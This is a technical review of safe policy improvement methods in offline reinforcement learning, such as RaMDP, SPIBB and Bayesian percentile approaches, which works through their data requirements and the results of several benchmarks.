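Prior knowledge can reduce the number of transitions that must be estimated from data. In the battery example of Petrik and colleagues, a physical model describes charging, so only the transitions between ten price levels are uncertain. Without the physical model, there would be 1,000 uncertain state-action pairs. If these are 100 states with ten actions each, the formula at δ = 0.1 requires about 6.8 times as many records per pair as per price level. Since there are also 100 times as many pairs as price levels, the physical model reduces the total number of records required by a factor of about 680.

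Petrik and Russell also show that less data is needed when the order of the states from best to worst is known. A harmful error then always shifts probability from better states to worse ones, so the guarantee only has to cover groups consisting of the k best states. There are |X| such groups, instead of 2^|X|. This reduces the number of records needed by a factor of 2.4 for the 25-state grid and by a factor of 6 for 100 states. Petrik and Russell introduced this uncertainty set mainly to show how loose the usual one is, and they also tried it on problems where nothing guarantees the ordering.

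*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses knowledge of which state-action pairs share transition probabilities. On a slippery grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere, even if its value is unknown. The method pools the records of these pairs before estimating the probabilities and applying SPIBB's threshold.

In the 25-state grid, pooling could reduce the total number of records RaMDP needs to accept the ten-step policy from 2.8 million to about 15,000, a factor of about 190. This would hold if all 100 state-action pairs shared one unknown distribution over four relative moves, because RaMDP would then have to estimate one distribution instead of 100.

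Pooling produced savings of a similar size in the paper's experiments with SPIBB, reducing the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude in the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. A separate technique removes actions that cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are. It compares the best possible outcome of one action with the worst possible outcome of another, so it needs only a map of the possible transitions, not data. Removing these actions reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude in two of the five environments and had no effect in the other three. A more thorough version that used a logic solver to find such actions was impractical. One solver took six hours to establish that a particular action could not be removed, and another had found no answer after twelve.

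Pooling makes unlucky data more damaging, because one wrong estimate affects many states. In three environments, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling. In rock-paper-scissors, raising SPIBB's threshold from 200 records to 1,000 reduced the effect.

All of these declines were within the loss that the theorem allows, but that loss is large. For rock-paper-scissors with δ = 0.05, it was 41.36 at a threshold of 200 and 19.09 at 1,000. The player wins or loses at most 1 in each of 20 rounds, so returns lie between −20 and 20, a range of 40. At a threshold of 200, even a policy that lost every round would be within the allowed loss.

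### Asking about one next state at a time

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, attack the term 2^|X| without assuming any extra knowledge. They reshape the MDP so that every action has at most two outcomes. Suppose that an offer can lead a customer to any of four states. The reshaped model replaces this transition with a series of questions:

1. Does the customer go to state 1?
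2. If not, does the customer go to state 2?
3. If not, is it state 3 or state 4?

Each yes-or-no question after the first gets an auxiliary state with no reward, no discounting and only one action. Multiplying the probabilities along the series gives the original transition probabilities, so every policy keeps the same return. The analyst can convert the log in the same way, so that one recorded move to state 3 becomes three answers (no, no and yes).

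With two outcomes, 2^|X| becomes 2², though the union bound has to cover more states. For SPIBB, the number of records needed per pair changes from

[32Vmax² / (ζ²(1−γ)²)] · log( 2|X||A| 2^|X| / δ )

to

[32Vmax² / (ζ²(1−γ)²)] · log( 8|X|²|A|² / δ )

where ζ is the allowed loss, as in SPIBB's theorem. The requirement now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The reshaping appears only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs unchanged with a lower threshold.

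With four actions and δ = 0.1, the formulas from Wienhöft and colleagues give a saving of a factor of 1.8 for 25 states, 4.8 for 100, and 10 for about 250. They describe the saving as already a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, which is more than their formulas give.

Wienhöft and colleagues also give a second version, which replaces Weissman's inequality with a calculation of how likely each possible value of a transition probability is, assuming that all values are equally plausible before seeing the data. For 100 states, γ = 0.95, values of at most 1 and an allowed loss of 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million records per state-action pair, the reshaped one 21 million and the second version about 16 million. The researchers call such numbers infeasible in practice.

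They therefore tested the method indirectly. They set SPIBB's threshold by hand, computed the corresponding allowed loss, and used their own bounds to find the lower thresholds for the same loss. On the 25-state grid, SPIBB with the second version's threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. The two other benchmarks, one with 376 states, showed a similar pattern.

The two-outcome error cannot replace e(x,a) in RaMDP. Suppose an action leads to 1,000 equally likely next states. For large N, the L1 distance between the true and estimated probabilities is typically about 25/√N, and the original formula covers this because it gives 37.5/√N. The error for a single two-outcome question is only 6.5/√N. One real step may consist of up to 999 of these questions, and their errors add up without discounting. The theorem of Wienhöft and colleagues keeps SPIBB's multiplier,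 4Vmax/(1−γ), which applies to a model with one transition per step, so the theorem does not seem to account for this accumulation of errors. A bound of this size may still be true, because errors in the probabilities affect a policy's return only if they change the expected value of the next state, and many don't change it.

### An audit of the bounds

Scholl and colleagues tested how useful the bounds are on the river task described earlier, where a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall. The task has 25 states and 5 actions, with γ = 0.95. The baseline policy had a return of 29.5, and the best possible policy has a return of 43.1. The researchers chose each algorithm's settings to make its guarantee meaningful. For algorithms that let the user set the allowed loss in advance, they set it to at most 8.

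SPIBB was ruled out before the test began. For an allowed loss of 8, Scholl and colleagues report a threshold of 1,832,114 records per pair at δ = 0.05, but that figure corresponds to δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 2.07 million. If the records were spread evenly over the 125 pairs, the log would need about 260 million steps before SPIBB changed the baseline policy.

The experiment compared DUIPI, the method with the variance-based penalty, with two versions of the repaired Soft-SPIBB that used different error functions. One error function came from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of records. The other came from an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which also uses the variance of the outcomes and so needs fewer records when outcomes hardly vary. The table shows the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs and the return that DUIPI guarantees.

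| Steps in the log | Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Soft-SPIBB, Maurer–Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Both versions of Soft-SPIBB guarantee a return of 21.5 throughout, which is 8 below the baseline. The Maurer–Pontil version did better with 500,000 steps than the Hoeffding version did with a million, so using the variance at least halved the data needed. Only DUIPI's guaranteed return rose clearly above the baseline, and it needed 500,000 steps. But its guarantee is the weakest in theory, since it ignores correlations between errors, approximates the variance and assumes that the values follow a normal distribution.

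The settings allowed each bound to fail in up to 1% of runs, but no bound failed in any run. Scholl and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds may be too loose.

The regular-customer example shows why variance matters so much. In the log, no customer who received the new offer ended up in a dispute. RaMDP can accept the offer once the shop is sure that the true dispute rate is below 1.67%. The standard formula needs about 10,400 records for that, because it allows for as much random variation as a coin toss has. The Maurer–Pontil inequality needs about 710. An exact calculation needs only 261, because if the true rate were 1.67% or more, the chance of 261 customers in a row without a dispute would be below 1.25%. That threshold is δ = 0.05 divided equally among the four pairs.

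Using the variance helps less when there are few records, because the Maurer–Pontil inequality has an extra term that makes it worse than Hoeffding's for small N. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the algorithms for performance alone, using it brought no significant improvement.

### What "safe" means under a posterior

Petrik's later work takes a Bayesian approach. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it with the logged data. The result, called the posterior, describes how plausible each model is given the data.

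This changes the meaning of the guarantee, which normally holds for 95% of the logs that the shop might have collected. In the Bayesian version, the log is fixed and the model is random. Petrik and Russell call an estimate of a policy's return safe if, given this log, the true return is at least as high as the estimate with probability 1−δ. If the estimate also exceeds the baseline's known return, the policy is safe in the usual sense with the same probability.

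The Bayesian guarantee applies to the shop's actual log, but it depends on the prior. In the earlier example, all four customers who received a renewal notice subscribed, although the true rate was one half. If the shop starts by treating all rates as equally likely, it ends up with a 3% probability that the rate is one half or less. If its prior is equivalent to having already seen nine successes and nine failures, that probability is 20%. Both calculations are correct, but at δ = 0.05 they lead to different decisions about the notice.

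A posterior also makes it easier to compare two given policies. The shop can draw a thousand models from it and compute the returns of the new policy and the baseline in each. The fraction of models in which the new policy is worse estimates the probability of a decline. This doesn't require finding the worst model in a set, so the hardness result from the 2016 paper doesn't apply. In the example of the confirmation messages, the new policy would have the higher return in every draw.

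### Smaller sets from a posterior

A straightforward way to build an uncertainty set from a posterior is to use a credible region, here the smallest L1 ball around the average model that contains nearly all of the probability. Petrik and Russell argue that this set is still much larger than necessary, because it protects the estimate for every policy and every possible set of state values at once. The shop needs protection only for the policy it will adopt and that policy's values.

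*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three outcomes, two worth 0.25 each and the third worth −1. The posterior corresponds to weights of 10, 10 and 1, so the third outcome is unlikely. Most of the uncertainty is about how the probability divides between the first two outcomes, which doesn't matter because they are worth the same. The credible region still has to be wide enough to cover this uncertainty, and in the worst model inside the region, that whole width goes toward making the third outcome more likely. At δ = 0.2, this gives a lower bound of 0.025, while the 20th percentile of the return is about 0.15 (the paper prints 0.17).

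Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, fits the sets to the values that matter:

1. Start with a guess at the state values.
2. For each state-action pair, use samples from the posterior to find a level that the expected value of the next state exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(|X||A|).
3. Build the smallest L1 ball whose worst case is no higher than this level.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls. If its state values are not yet covered, add them to the list, and enlarge or move the balls so that they work for every set of values on the list.
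5. Stop when the balls cover the values of the current solution.

The loop may never stop by itself, so after a fixed number of rounds the analyst can switch to credible regions for the pairs still not covered.

Petrik and Russell measured the failure rate, which is how often the lower bound exceeded the true return. It should be about 5% at δ = 0.05. In a test with one action and five next states, repeated on 200 simulated logs, the failure rate was 0% for both the standard formula and credible regions, and 5% for RSVF. In two complete MDPs, RSVF gave the tightest bounds of the three, but its failure rate was 0%, so even its sets were larger than necessary, partly because they were still rectangular.

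Lobo and colleagues run value iteration on about a thousand models drawn from the posterior, without constructing explicit uncertainty sets. For each action, they compute the reward plus the discounted value of the next state in every sampled model, and keep a low percentile of the results. If the percentile is δ/|X|, the final value of any policy is a lower bound on its true return with posterior probability at least 1−δ.

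They prove that, with plenty of data, a credible region is wider in at least one direction than the set their method implicitly uses. The ratio of the widths grows with the square root of the number of states. At the 5% level, it is at least 3.7 for 25 states and 6.7 for 100. Because errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, offsetting a ratio of 3.7 would take about 13 times as much data.

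Lobo and colleagues tested the methods on swimming up a river, managing an inventory and controlling a pest population. The table gives the return that each policy reached or exceeded in 95% of the test models.

| Task | Percentile method | Credible region (L1) | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 68.5 | 67.3 | 51.5 |
| Inventory | 458 | 370 | 0 |
| Pest population | −4,577 | −6,013 | −9,127 |

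With the standard formula, the inventory policy earned nothing. Credible regions recovered most of the loss in the river and inventory tasks, and a version that weights the states by importance came within 1% of the percentile method on both. The test models came from the same posterior as the planning models, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a policy can fall below its guaranteed return when the prior is wrong.

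## The original simulations: a customer grid and battery trading

Under the standard formula, RaMDP can need millions of records to accept a clear improvement, even in a small task. The two original papers tested it on small simulated tasks with a few thousand records. RaMDP was safe in these tests but gained little. The approximate regret method, which treats the baseline's transitions as known and has no safety guarantee, gained the most.

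### The customer grid

The 2015 paper by Chow and colleagues ends with one numerical example, a simulation that loosely models how customers interact with an online system. Petrik and colleagues describe a task of the same kind in detail. The customer's state has two parts. One of 12 columns gives the stage of the interaction with the website, and one of 3 rows stands for something harder to observe, such as overall satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column:

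| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

There is a small peak at column 4, and the best columns lie beyond a stretch of losses.

The shop has four actions. Left and right are meant to move the customer by one column. They fail 90% of the time in row 1, 20% in row 2 and 30% in row 3, and a failure sends the customer to a random column. Up and down always change the row where possible, but they also send the customer to a random column. Every customer starts in column 1 of row 1.

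The baseline is the policy that would be best if the row didn't matter, like the policy of a firm that tracks what its customers do but not how satisfied they are. It therefore misses the benefit of moving up from row 1. Moving up always sends the customer to a random column, but left and right already do so nine times out of ten in that row, and moving up also takes the customer to the row where later moves usually work.

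The data, up to 3,000 transitions, came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Each method computed a policy from the same kind of data, and the researchers measured that policy's return as a percentage improvement over the baseline. The 2016 results are averages over 40 runs. The 2015 chart has the same axes and compares the same four methods, so the two charts are best treated as one piece of evidence.

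Both papers plot the results as curves, on an axis from −20% to +40%, and their text gives no values. With few samples, the policy computed by treating the estimated model as correct did significantly worse than the baseline. According to Chow and colleagues, RaMDP was safe but "overly conservative", and the robust MDP was also safe but much less conservative. The approximate regret method improved significantly on the baseline even with few samples, where its lead over the other methods was largest.

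The 2015 chart leaves out one of the paper's four algorithms, the augmented robust MDP. This algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return in the estimated model among those whose worst-case return is at least the baseline's. It solves a series of robust MDPs, each with a different weight on this safety condition. The shop would also have to run a live simulation alongside the real system, because the policy's choices depend on the states of both the real and the simulated customer.

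This algorithm's extra computation can lead to a better policy than the robust MDP's, but not to more frequent changes, although Chow and colleagues present it as more likely to find a safe change. A policy that meets the algorithm's condition exists only if the highest worst-case return is at least the baseline's return. In that case, the robust MDP's candidate also passes its own test, except in exact ties.

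### Why RaMDP kept the baseline

Petrik and colleagues call RaMDP's results "extremely conservative" in an appendix. The size of the penalty explains this. The paper doesn't give the grid's discount factor, but at γ = 0.9 no policy with an average error above 0.22 can pass the acceptance test, as calculated earlier. The limit for the grid is lower, about 0.18, because its rewards run from −3 to 5 and so aren't centred on zero.

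The largest log in the chart, with 3,000 samples, is far too small to reduce the error to 0.18. If the samples are spread evenly over the 144 state-action pairs, each pair has about 21 records, and the standard formula gives an error of 1.78 at δ = 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.18 would take about 2,100 records per pair, or about 300,000 in total, a hundred times as many as the log contains.

The same arithmetic is hard to reconcile with the success of the approximate regret method. With an error of 1.78, the worst model moves 89% of an action's probability to the least valuable state. An action evaluated under this model can hardly ever beat the baseline's action, whose error the method sets to zero. The method should therefore have copied the baseline almost everywhere, but the papers report significant gains from much smaller logs.

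Uneven coverage would give some pairs more records, but not enough to explain this. Perhaps the experiment used smaller errors than the published formula gives, or the axis counts something other than single transitions. If the errors were smaller, the theorem's probability of safety doesn't apply to the policies in the chart.

### Why the regret method gained with few samples

RaMDP and the robust MDP each produce one complete policy, which the acceptance test adopts or rejects as a whole. Chow and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a task that has two separate halves. Suppose each half contains half of a shop's customers. In the first half, the model is precise, and a new policy earns 10 where the baseline earns 0. In the second half, the data are poor, and the baseline's action could return anything from −10 to 10.

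The sensible choice is to change the policy in the first half and keep the baseline in the second, for an average gain of 5. But the worst-case return is then the average of 10 and −10, which is 0. If the baseline actually earns 4 in the second half, its overall return is 2, so the test rejects the change. The approximate regret method has no acceptance test. It treats the second half as known because the new policy matches the baseline there, so it takes the gain in the first half.

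The method also benefits from how the researchers built the baseline, which is optimal except that it ignores the row. The baseline still gets a lot right, including which columns are worth reaching, so copying it where data are scarce adds knowledge that isn't in the log. A real firm's rule may contain similar knowledge from experience, but the grid simulation doesn't show how well the method would work with a worse baseline.

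One of the method's two justifications, that the baseline usually produces the log, doesn't apply to the grid because a random policy produced that log. The baseline's action therefore has about as many records as each of the other three, so the errors the method leaves out are as large as those it includes.

The random policy also made the task easier for every method, because a log from this fixed baseline would have had no data on the alternatives.

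### Battery trading

The second task in the 2016 paper is to buy energy when it is cheap, store it in a battery and sell it when it is expensive. The trader observes the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price, then decides how much to buy or sell. The charge, the price and the trade each have 10 levels. The reward is the money from the trade minus the cost of wear on the battery.

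The battery trading task comes from Petrik and Wu's *Optimal Threshold Control for Energy Arbitrage with Degradable Battery Storage*, which simulated five years of daily trading with a model of New England energy prices from 2001 to 2013. In their simulations, when a policy ignored battery wear, the lost capacity cost more than the trading earned. The 2016 version uses prices between 0 and 10, and the expected next price equals the current one.

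Petrik and colleagues treat the battery's physics as known, so the log only has to cover moves between 10 price levels instead of 1,000 state-action pairs. The largest log in the chart has 5,500 samples, or 550 per price level if they are spread evenly. With 550 samples, the standard formula gives an error of 0.21 at δ = 0.05. If the same log were spread over 1,000 pairs, each would have five or six samples, and the formula would be uninformative because it needs at least 40 samples of every pair to give an error below the maximum of 2.

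The trader's actions also don't affect how the price moves, so each recorded price change is evidence about every action at every level of charge. The baseline that generates the log therefore doesn't have to vary its actions.

The guarantee covers errors only in the part of the model treated as uncertain. Petrik and Wu model wear as a function of charge alone, leaving out temperature and current, and note that actual wear depends on how the battery is built. They also assume that trading doesn't affect prices. A trader whose battery wears out faster than expected could lose money even if the price model were perfect.

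The baseline in this task is the best policy for a version of the task with 3 price levels instead of 10. Low prices are more common in the data, so the model is most reliable at low prices. The approximate regret method can refine the trading rule there and keep the baseline's rule at the rare high prices. It did best in most cases, based on averages over five runs.

The final paper adds that a robust MDP "with no baseline policy" performed about as well as trusting the estimated model. This partly answers the referee who asked about the robust MDP without its acceptance test. In this task at least, caution about the model wasn't enough to improve the results, and the gain came from using the baseline.

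The size of the gain is unclear because the chart's axis runs from −0.20 to 0.15 but is labeled as a percentage. If the label is correct, no difference exceeds 0.2%. If the values are fractions, the range is −20% to 15%, which would be similar to the grid results.

RaMDP doesn't appear in the battery chart. The discount factor is 0.9999, so its penalty is 9,999 times Rmax times the error, and no policy with an average error above 0.0002 could pass the acceptance test. Under the standard error formula, getting errors that low would take more than 600 million records of every price level. At one price a day, even a single level would take at least 1.7 million years. The robust MDP is less affected because its penalty depends on how much the values of different states differ, and those values differ little because all traders face the same long future of prices wherever they start.

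Another referee for Petrik and colleagues doubted that the transitions under the baseline's actions could count as known in an energy market, and asked whether the action controlled the price. It doesn't, which makes the assumption harder to defend. The algorithm treats the next price as certain if the trader follows the baseline and as uncertain otherwise, although the price is the same either way. If the trader knew how prices moved after the baseline's action, they would also know how prices moved after every other action. All the errors would then be zero, and the method would use the estimated model as is.

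In this task, the method's uncertainty set penalizes departing from the baseline at prices with few records. That may be a sensible rule for trading, but it doesn't describe what the trader is unsure about.

### Averages over few runs

Petrik and colleagues write that the approximate regret method "reliably computes policies that are safe" in the grid. The chart can't establish this because it shows averages, and safety depends on the result from each log. An average improvement of 10% over 40 runs could include two runs that ended 50% below the baseline, if the other 38 improved by about 13% on average. Those two runs would matter to a firm with only one log.

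Even a count of failures would be a poor estimate of the failure rate with so few runs. If a method failed on 5% of logs, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no failures in 40 runs and a 77% chance of seeing none in five. It takes 59 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Later benchmarks by other researchers use many more runs and report the worst ones separately.

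Both tasks also avoid the most dangerous case for the approximate regret method, in which the new policy leads to states that the baseline rarely reached, as in the free-trial example. In the grid, the random policy tried the baseline's action about as often as any other in every state. In battery trading, the trader doesn't influence prices, so no policy can lead to unfamiliar ones. A firm whose log comes from its own baseline has neither protection.

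## Independent benchmarks with a tuned penalty

The original simulations had 40 runs or fewer, too few to show how often RaMDP leaves a firm worse off. Laroche and colleagues later tested it on 100,000 simulated logs of each size and reported both the overall average and the average over the worst 1% of runs (the 1%-CVaR). RaMDP was among the best methods on average, but with small logs its worst runs fell well below the baseline. However, it produced new policies only after they shrank the penalty and dropped the acceptance test, and the proof of safety requires both the original penalty and the test.

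### The gridworld

The main task is the 25-state grid used earlier to work out how much data RaMDP needs. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the top-right one. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The best policy has a return of 0.6, and the baseline, a fixed stochastic policy, has 0.4.

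In each run, Laroche and colleagues generated a new log with the baseline, trained a policy on it with each method, and computed each policy's true return. The logs contained 10 to 10,000 trajectories. With 100,000 runs, the 1%-CVaR is the average over the worst 1,000, so chance has almost no effect on the comparison.

The competitors were the naive policy, the robust MDP, RaMDP, SPIBB and its looser variant, and high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI). HCPI trains a policy on one part of the log and uses the rest to check mixtures of that policy with the baseline.

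### Two changes to RaMDP

The theoretical penalty calculated earlier for the grid is about 132/√N per step. Laroche and colleagues use a version that also covers errors in the rewards, which they estimate from the log. It comes to about 141/√N, but they print it as 100/√N, apparently because they left out a factor of 2 under the square root.

If a trajectory takes about twenty steps, the largest logs have around 2,000 records per state-action pair. Even then, the penalty is about 3 per step in a task where the agent can earn 1 in total, so the acceptance test failed in every run. The robust MDP failed its test too, and Laroche and colleagues report that it always fell back on the baseline with fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

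They therefore replaced the penalty with

κ/√N

where κ is a number the analyst chooses. They tried 21 values between 0.0001 and 100, and they ran the resulting policies without an acceptance test.

RaMDP as Petrik and colleagues defined it would have kept the baseline every time, with a return of 0.4, no failures and no improvement. The successes and failures in the benchmark come from the tuned version. Laroche and colleagues also ran the robust MDP without its test, so its results come from a modified version too.

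### A narrow working range

Only κ = 0.003 worked well in the gridworld. At 0.002 or below, the results were very close to those of the naive policy, as if there were no penalty. At 0.004 or above, the agent stopped going near the goal.

With κ = 0.003, RaMDP and the looser variant of SPIBB had the highest average returns. The naive policy improved on the baseline on average, but its average return did not rise steadily as the log grew and stayed well below the optimum. The 1%-CVaR gave a different ranking. RaMDP's worst policies were far worse than the baseline when the log was small, while the looser variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline and HCPI was nearly safe. The robust MDP's worst runs scored too low to appear on the chart.

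Laroche and colleagues trace the naive policy's failures to actions that the baseline rarely takes, some of which have only one or two records even in a large log. A small κ does little to prevent such failures. κ has to be small enough that the agent still goes to the goal despite the penalties along the way, and penalties that small may not outweigh a lucky record.

When the logs came from a policy that acted at random, RaMDP no longer improved on the naive policy, which was safe from 100 trajectories onwards. This is probably because random actions spread the records evenly across the actions in each state, so the penalty is about the same for each action and hardly changes their ranking.

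The reported values of κ are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. At κ = 0.004, the penalty for any recorded state-action pair is at most 0.004 per step, or 0.004/(1 − 0.95) = 0.08 in total. An agent that repeated the baseline's logged moves would still have a return of about 0.3 in the penalised model, whereas an agent that avoided the goal would get no reward. A planner using the printed formula would therefore always head for the goal.

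The software may have kept the factor 1/(1−γ) = 20 from the theoretical penalty. The working value of 0.003 would then correspond to 0.06 in the printed formula, close to the 0.05 that another group later chose for a similar task. The tuned penalty is about 2,400 times smaller than the theoretical one if the software kept this factor, and about 47,000 times smaller if it did not.

### Why a penalty can keep the agent away from the goal

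The agent incurs penalties whether it goes to the goal or stays away, and the size of each penalty depends on the number of records. Suppose the agent can reach the goal in ten steps, using moves with 4 records each. It could instead wander forever in the middle of the grid, where every move has 400 records. Wandering earns no reward, but its penalty per step is a tenth as large. The table gives the return of each policy in the penalised model, with γ = 0.95.

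| κ | Go to the goal | Wander in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | −0.57 | −0.30 |
| 141 | −565 | −141 |

Wandering becomes the better choice once κ exceeds about 0.21. The change is abrupt because the planner compares whole policies and switches from one to the other at the threshold. More data in the middle of the grid would make wandering even more attractive, although it would provide no information about the goal.

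Laroche and colleagues give the same explanation for the robust MDP's failure in the gridworld. Its policies stayed in the centre, where the log had the most transitions and the model could confidently predict a reward of zero. Some states near the goal had few records, so the worst case there was bad. The similarity is expected, since Kumar and colleagues proved that a robust MDP of this kind is an ordinary MDP with a penalty on the reward.

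The acceptance test would have rejected these policies and kept the baseline, because a policy that never reaches the goal has a return of at most zero in the penalised model, below the baseline's 0.4. The original algorithm uses the penalty to produce a lower bound for this test. Without the test, the penalty favours familiar states, which helps only if those states are good.

### Weak baselines and strong ones

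Laroche and colleagues then generated a new random MDP for every run, to see whether the results depended on the grid. Each MDP has 50 states and 4 actions (an appendix gives 25 states), and each action can lead to four states. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the state that is hardest to reach from the start.

They also varied the quality of the baseline with a number η between 0.1 and 0.9. At η = 0.9, the baseline's return is nine-tenths of the way from a random policy's return to the best possible return. They scored each new policy by its gain over the baseline divided by the largest possible gain, so the baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

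With a weak baseline (η = 0.1), RaMDP and the naive policy had the best average and worst-case results. SPIBB was too cautious with small logs because it kept copying the weak baseline. With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), RaMDP was still among the best on average, just behind the looser variant of SPIBB. But RaMDP and every other method outside the SPIBB family were unsafe by 1%-CVaR. Across all the baselines, RaMDP was unsafe over a large range of settings, namely those with strong baselines or small logs.

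Part of this contrast arises because each score is relative to the baseline, so a policy no better than random action scores −0.11 against the weak baseline and −9 against the strong one. This is still the right measure for a firm, because its loss depends on how good its current rule is. A rule that a firm has used for years is often reasonably good, and the tuned RaMDP is most dangerous in that case.

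The random MDPs also test whether a value of κ carries over from one task to another. With κ still at 0.003, RaMDP was much less safe than in the gridworld. The researchers concluded that the gridworld had probably favoured RaMDP.

A different κ would not have solved the problem. Nadjahi and colleagues varied κ and the size of the log on random MDPs with the strong baseline, and the average over the worst 0.1% of runs was below the baseline for almost every combination. They also found a sharp threshold at κ = 0.0035. At or above that value, the agent no longer tried to reach the goal. Their own method, Soft-SPIBB, changed more gradually as its hyperparameter varied, and it worked over a fourfold range of values.

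Simão and colleagues repeated the comparison with 250,000 runs per setting. RaMDP again had a high average, but its worst results were often much worse than those of a policy that imitated the baseline as estimated from the log.

### The helicopter

In the third task of Laroche and colleagues, a helicopter flies across a square towards the top-right corner. Its state has two positions and two speeds, all continuous, so no state ever recurs exactly. Each of the nine actions applies either thrust in some direction or no thrust. The flight ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter goes too fast. Otherwise it ends when the helicopter leaves the square, with a reward between −1 and 10 that depends on how close it is to the corner.

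A neural network estimates the value of each action using DQN (deep Q-network), a standard method. The researchers replaced exact counts with pseudo-counts because exact counts would nearly always be zero. Each record of the same action adds between 0 and 1 to the pseudo-count, depending on how near its state is to the state being evaluated.

The rewards are larger than in the grid, so Laroche and colleagues expected to need a larger κ. They tried eight values from 0.001 to 0.1 on logs of 10,000 transitions, with 75 runs for each. RaMDP did slightly better than plain DQN but stayed far below the baseline at every value, and they left it out of the main charts.

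The first search did not try high enough values of κ. Simão and colleagues, building on the tuning by Nadjahi and colleagues, used κ = 1, ten times the highest value in that search, and RaMDP then beat the baseline in most runs. Their pseudo-counts include an extra scale setting, so the two values may not be strictly comparable. They generated 1,000 logs of each size. The 1% quantile in the table is the return that all but the worst 1% of runs exceeded. The baseline's average return was 2.27.

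| Method | Transitions | Runs above the baseline | Average return | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 10,000 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| RaMDP, κ = 1 | 10,000 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| SPIBB | 10,000 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 10,000 | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Plain DQN | 3,000 | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| RaMDP, κ = 1.75 | 3,000 | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| SPIBB | 3,000 | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 |
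| Soft-SPIBB | 3,000 | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 |

With 10,000 transitions, RaMDP raised the average return by about 40%, but one run in eight still ended below the baseline, some far below it. With 3,000 transitions, it almost always lowered the return, even with a κ chosen for that log size.

The SPIBB methods in the table used the true baseline policy, which this version of RaMDP doesn't use. When SPIBB used a neural network's imitation of the baseline instead, its average with 10,000 transitions fell to 2.97, below RaMDP's. It remained more reliable than RaMDP, with 97.3% of runs above the baseline and a 1% quantile of 2.15.

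A penalty on every step can also favor early crashes, because a crash gives a reward of −1 but ends all further penalties. With a large enough κ, the adjusted reward makes crashing early better than flying on. Many of RaMDP's results with 3,000 transitions were close to −1, which would fit this explanation. But plain DQN has no penalty and did even worse, so the network's own errors may be the cause.

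### Penalising values or restricting policies

The benchmarks so far came from a single group. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reports independent tests with new settings, a new task and two more competing methods. It also proposes an explanation for the pattern, based on how each method uses its uncertainty estimate.

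The benchmark study classifies RaMDP, DUIPI (which uses a variance-based penalty) and R-MIN as methods that penalise values, and the SPIBB methods as ones that restrict policies. R-MIN assigns the lowest possible value to any state-action pair with no more than a set number of records, which was three in these tests.

As the dataset shrinks, a method that restricts policy changes, such as SPIBB, returns a policy closer to the baseline. A penalising method without an acceptance test still returns the policy with the highest penalised value, which may be very different from the baseline.

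The first benchmark used random MDPs with 50 states and a strong baseline (η = 0.9). Because the researchers built the baseline from the best policy, it reflected information that no real firm would have. To compensate, they turned one more state into a goal after building the baseline, so the baseline did not account for that goal.

The second was the river task, in which a boat earns more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall but starts again upstream if it goes over. The hand-written baseline steers for the middle of the river and paddles back once there. Scholl and colleagues report a return of 29.8 for this baseline, 20.7 for a random policy, and 43.1 for the best policy.

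They tuned every method separately for each benchmark and ran it 10,000 times. The results come as curves, which they describe as follows.

| | Random MDPs | River |
|---|---|---|
| RaMDP's κ | 0.05 | 2 |
| RaMDP's average return | Best, with DUIPI, from 20 trajectories onwards | Best of all methods |
| RaMDP's 1%-CVaR | Very poor, especially with few trajectories | Below the SPIBB methods |
| Best 1%-CVaR | SPIBB methods with small logs, DUIPI with large ones | A variant of Soft-SPIBB |

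RaMDP therefore had a high average and poor worst runs in another group's tests too, with a different κ and a different kind of task. Its success on the river also fits the idea that the penalty favors familiar states. The baseline keeps the boat near the middle, so the familiar states on the river are moderately good, while those in the grid may be worth nothing.

Whether an algorithm penalises or restricts doesn't fully explain the results. DUIPI penalises values, yet it had the best worst-case results on the random MDPs once the log had at least 100 trajectories. A better estimate of uncertainty can apparently make up for the lack of a restriction. On the river, where DUIPI seems to have estimated the variance badly, its average result was among the worst.

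DUIPI is also a mixed case. Its original form sometimes chose actions that never occurred in the log, so Scholl and colleagues added a rule that bars such actions wherever possible. They report that this greatly improved its performance.

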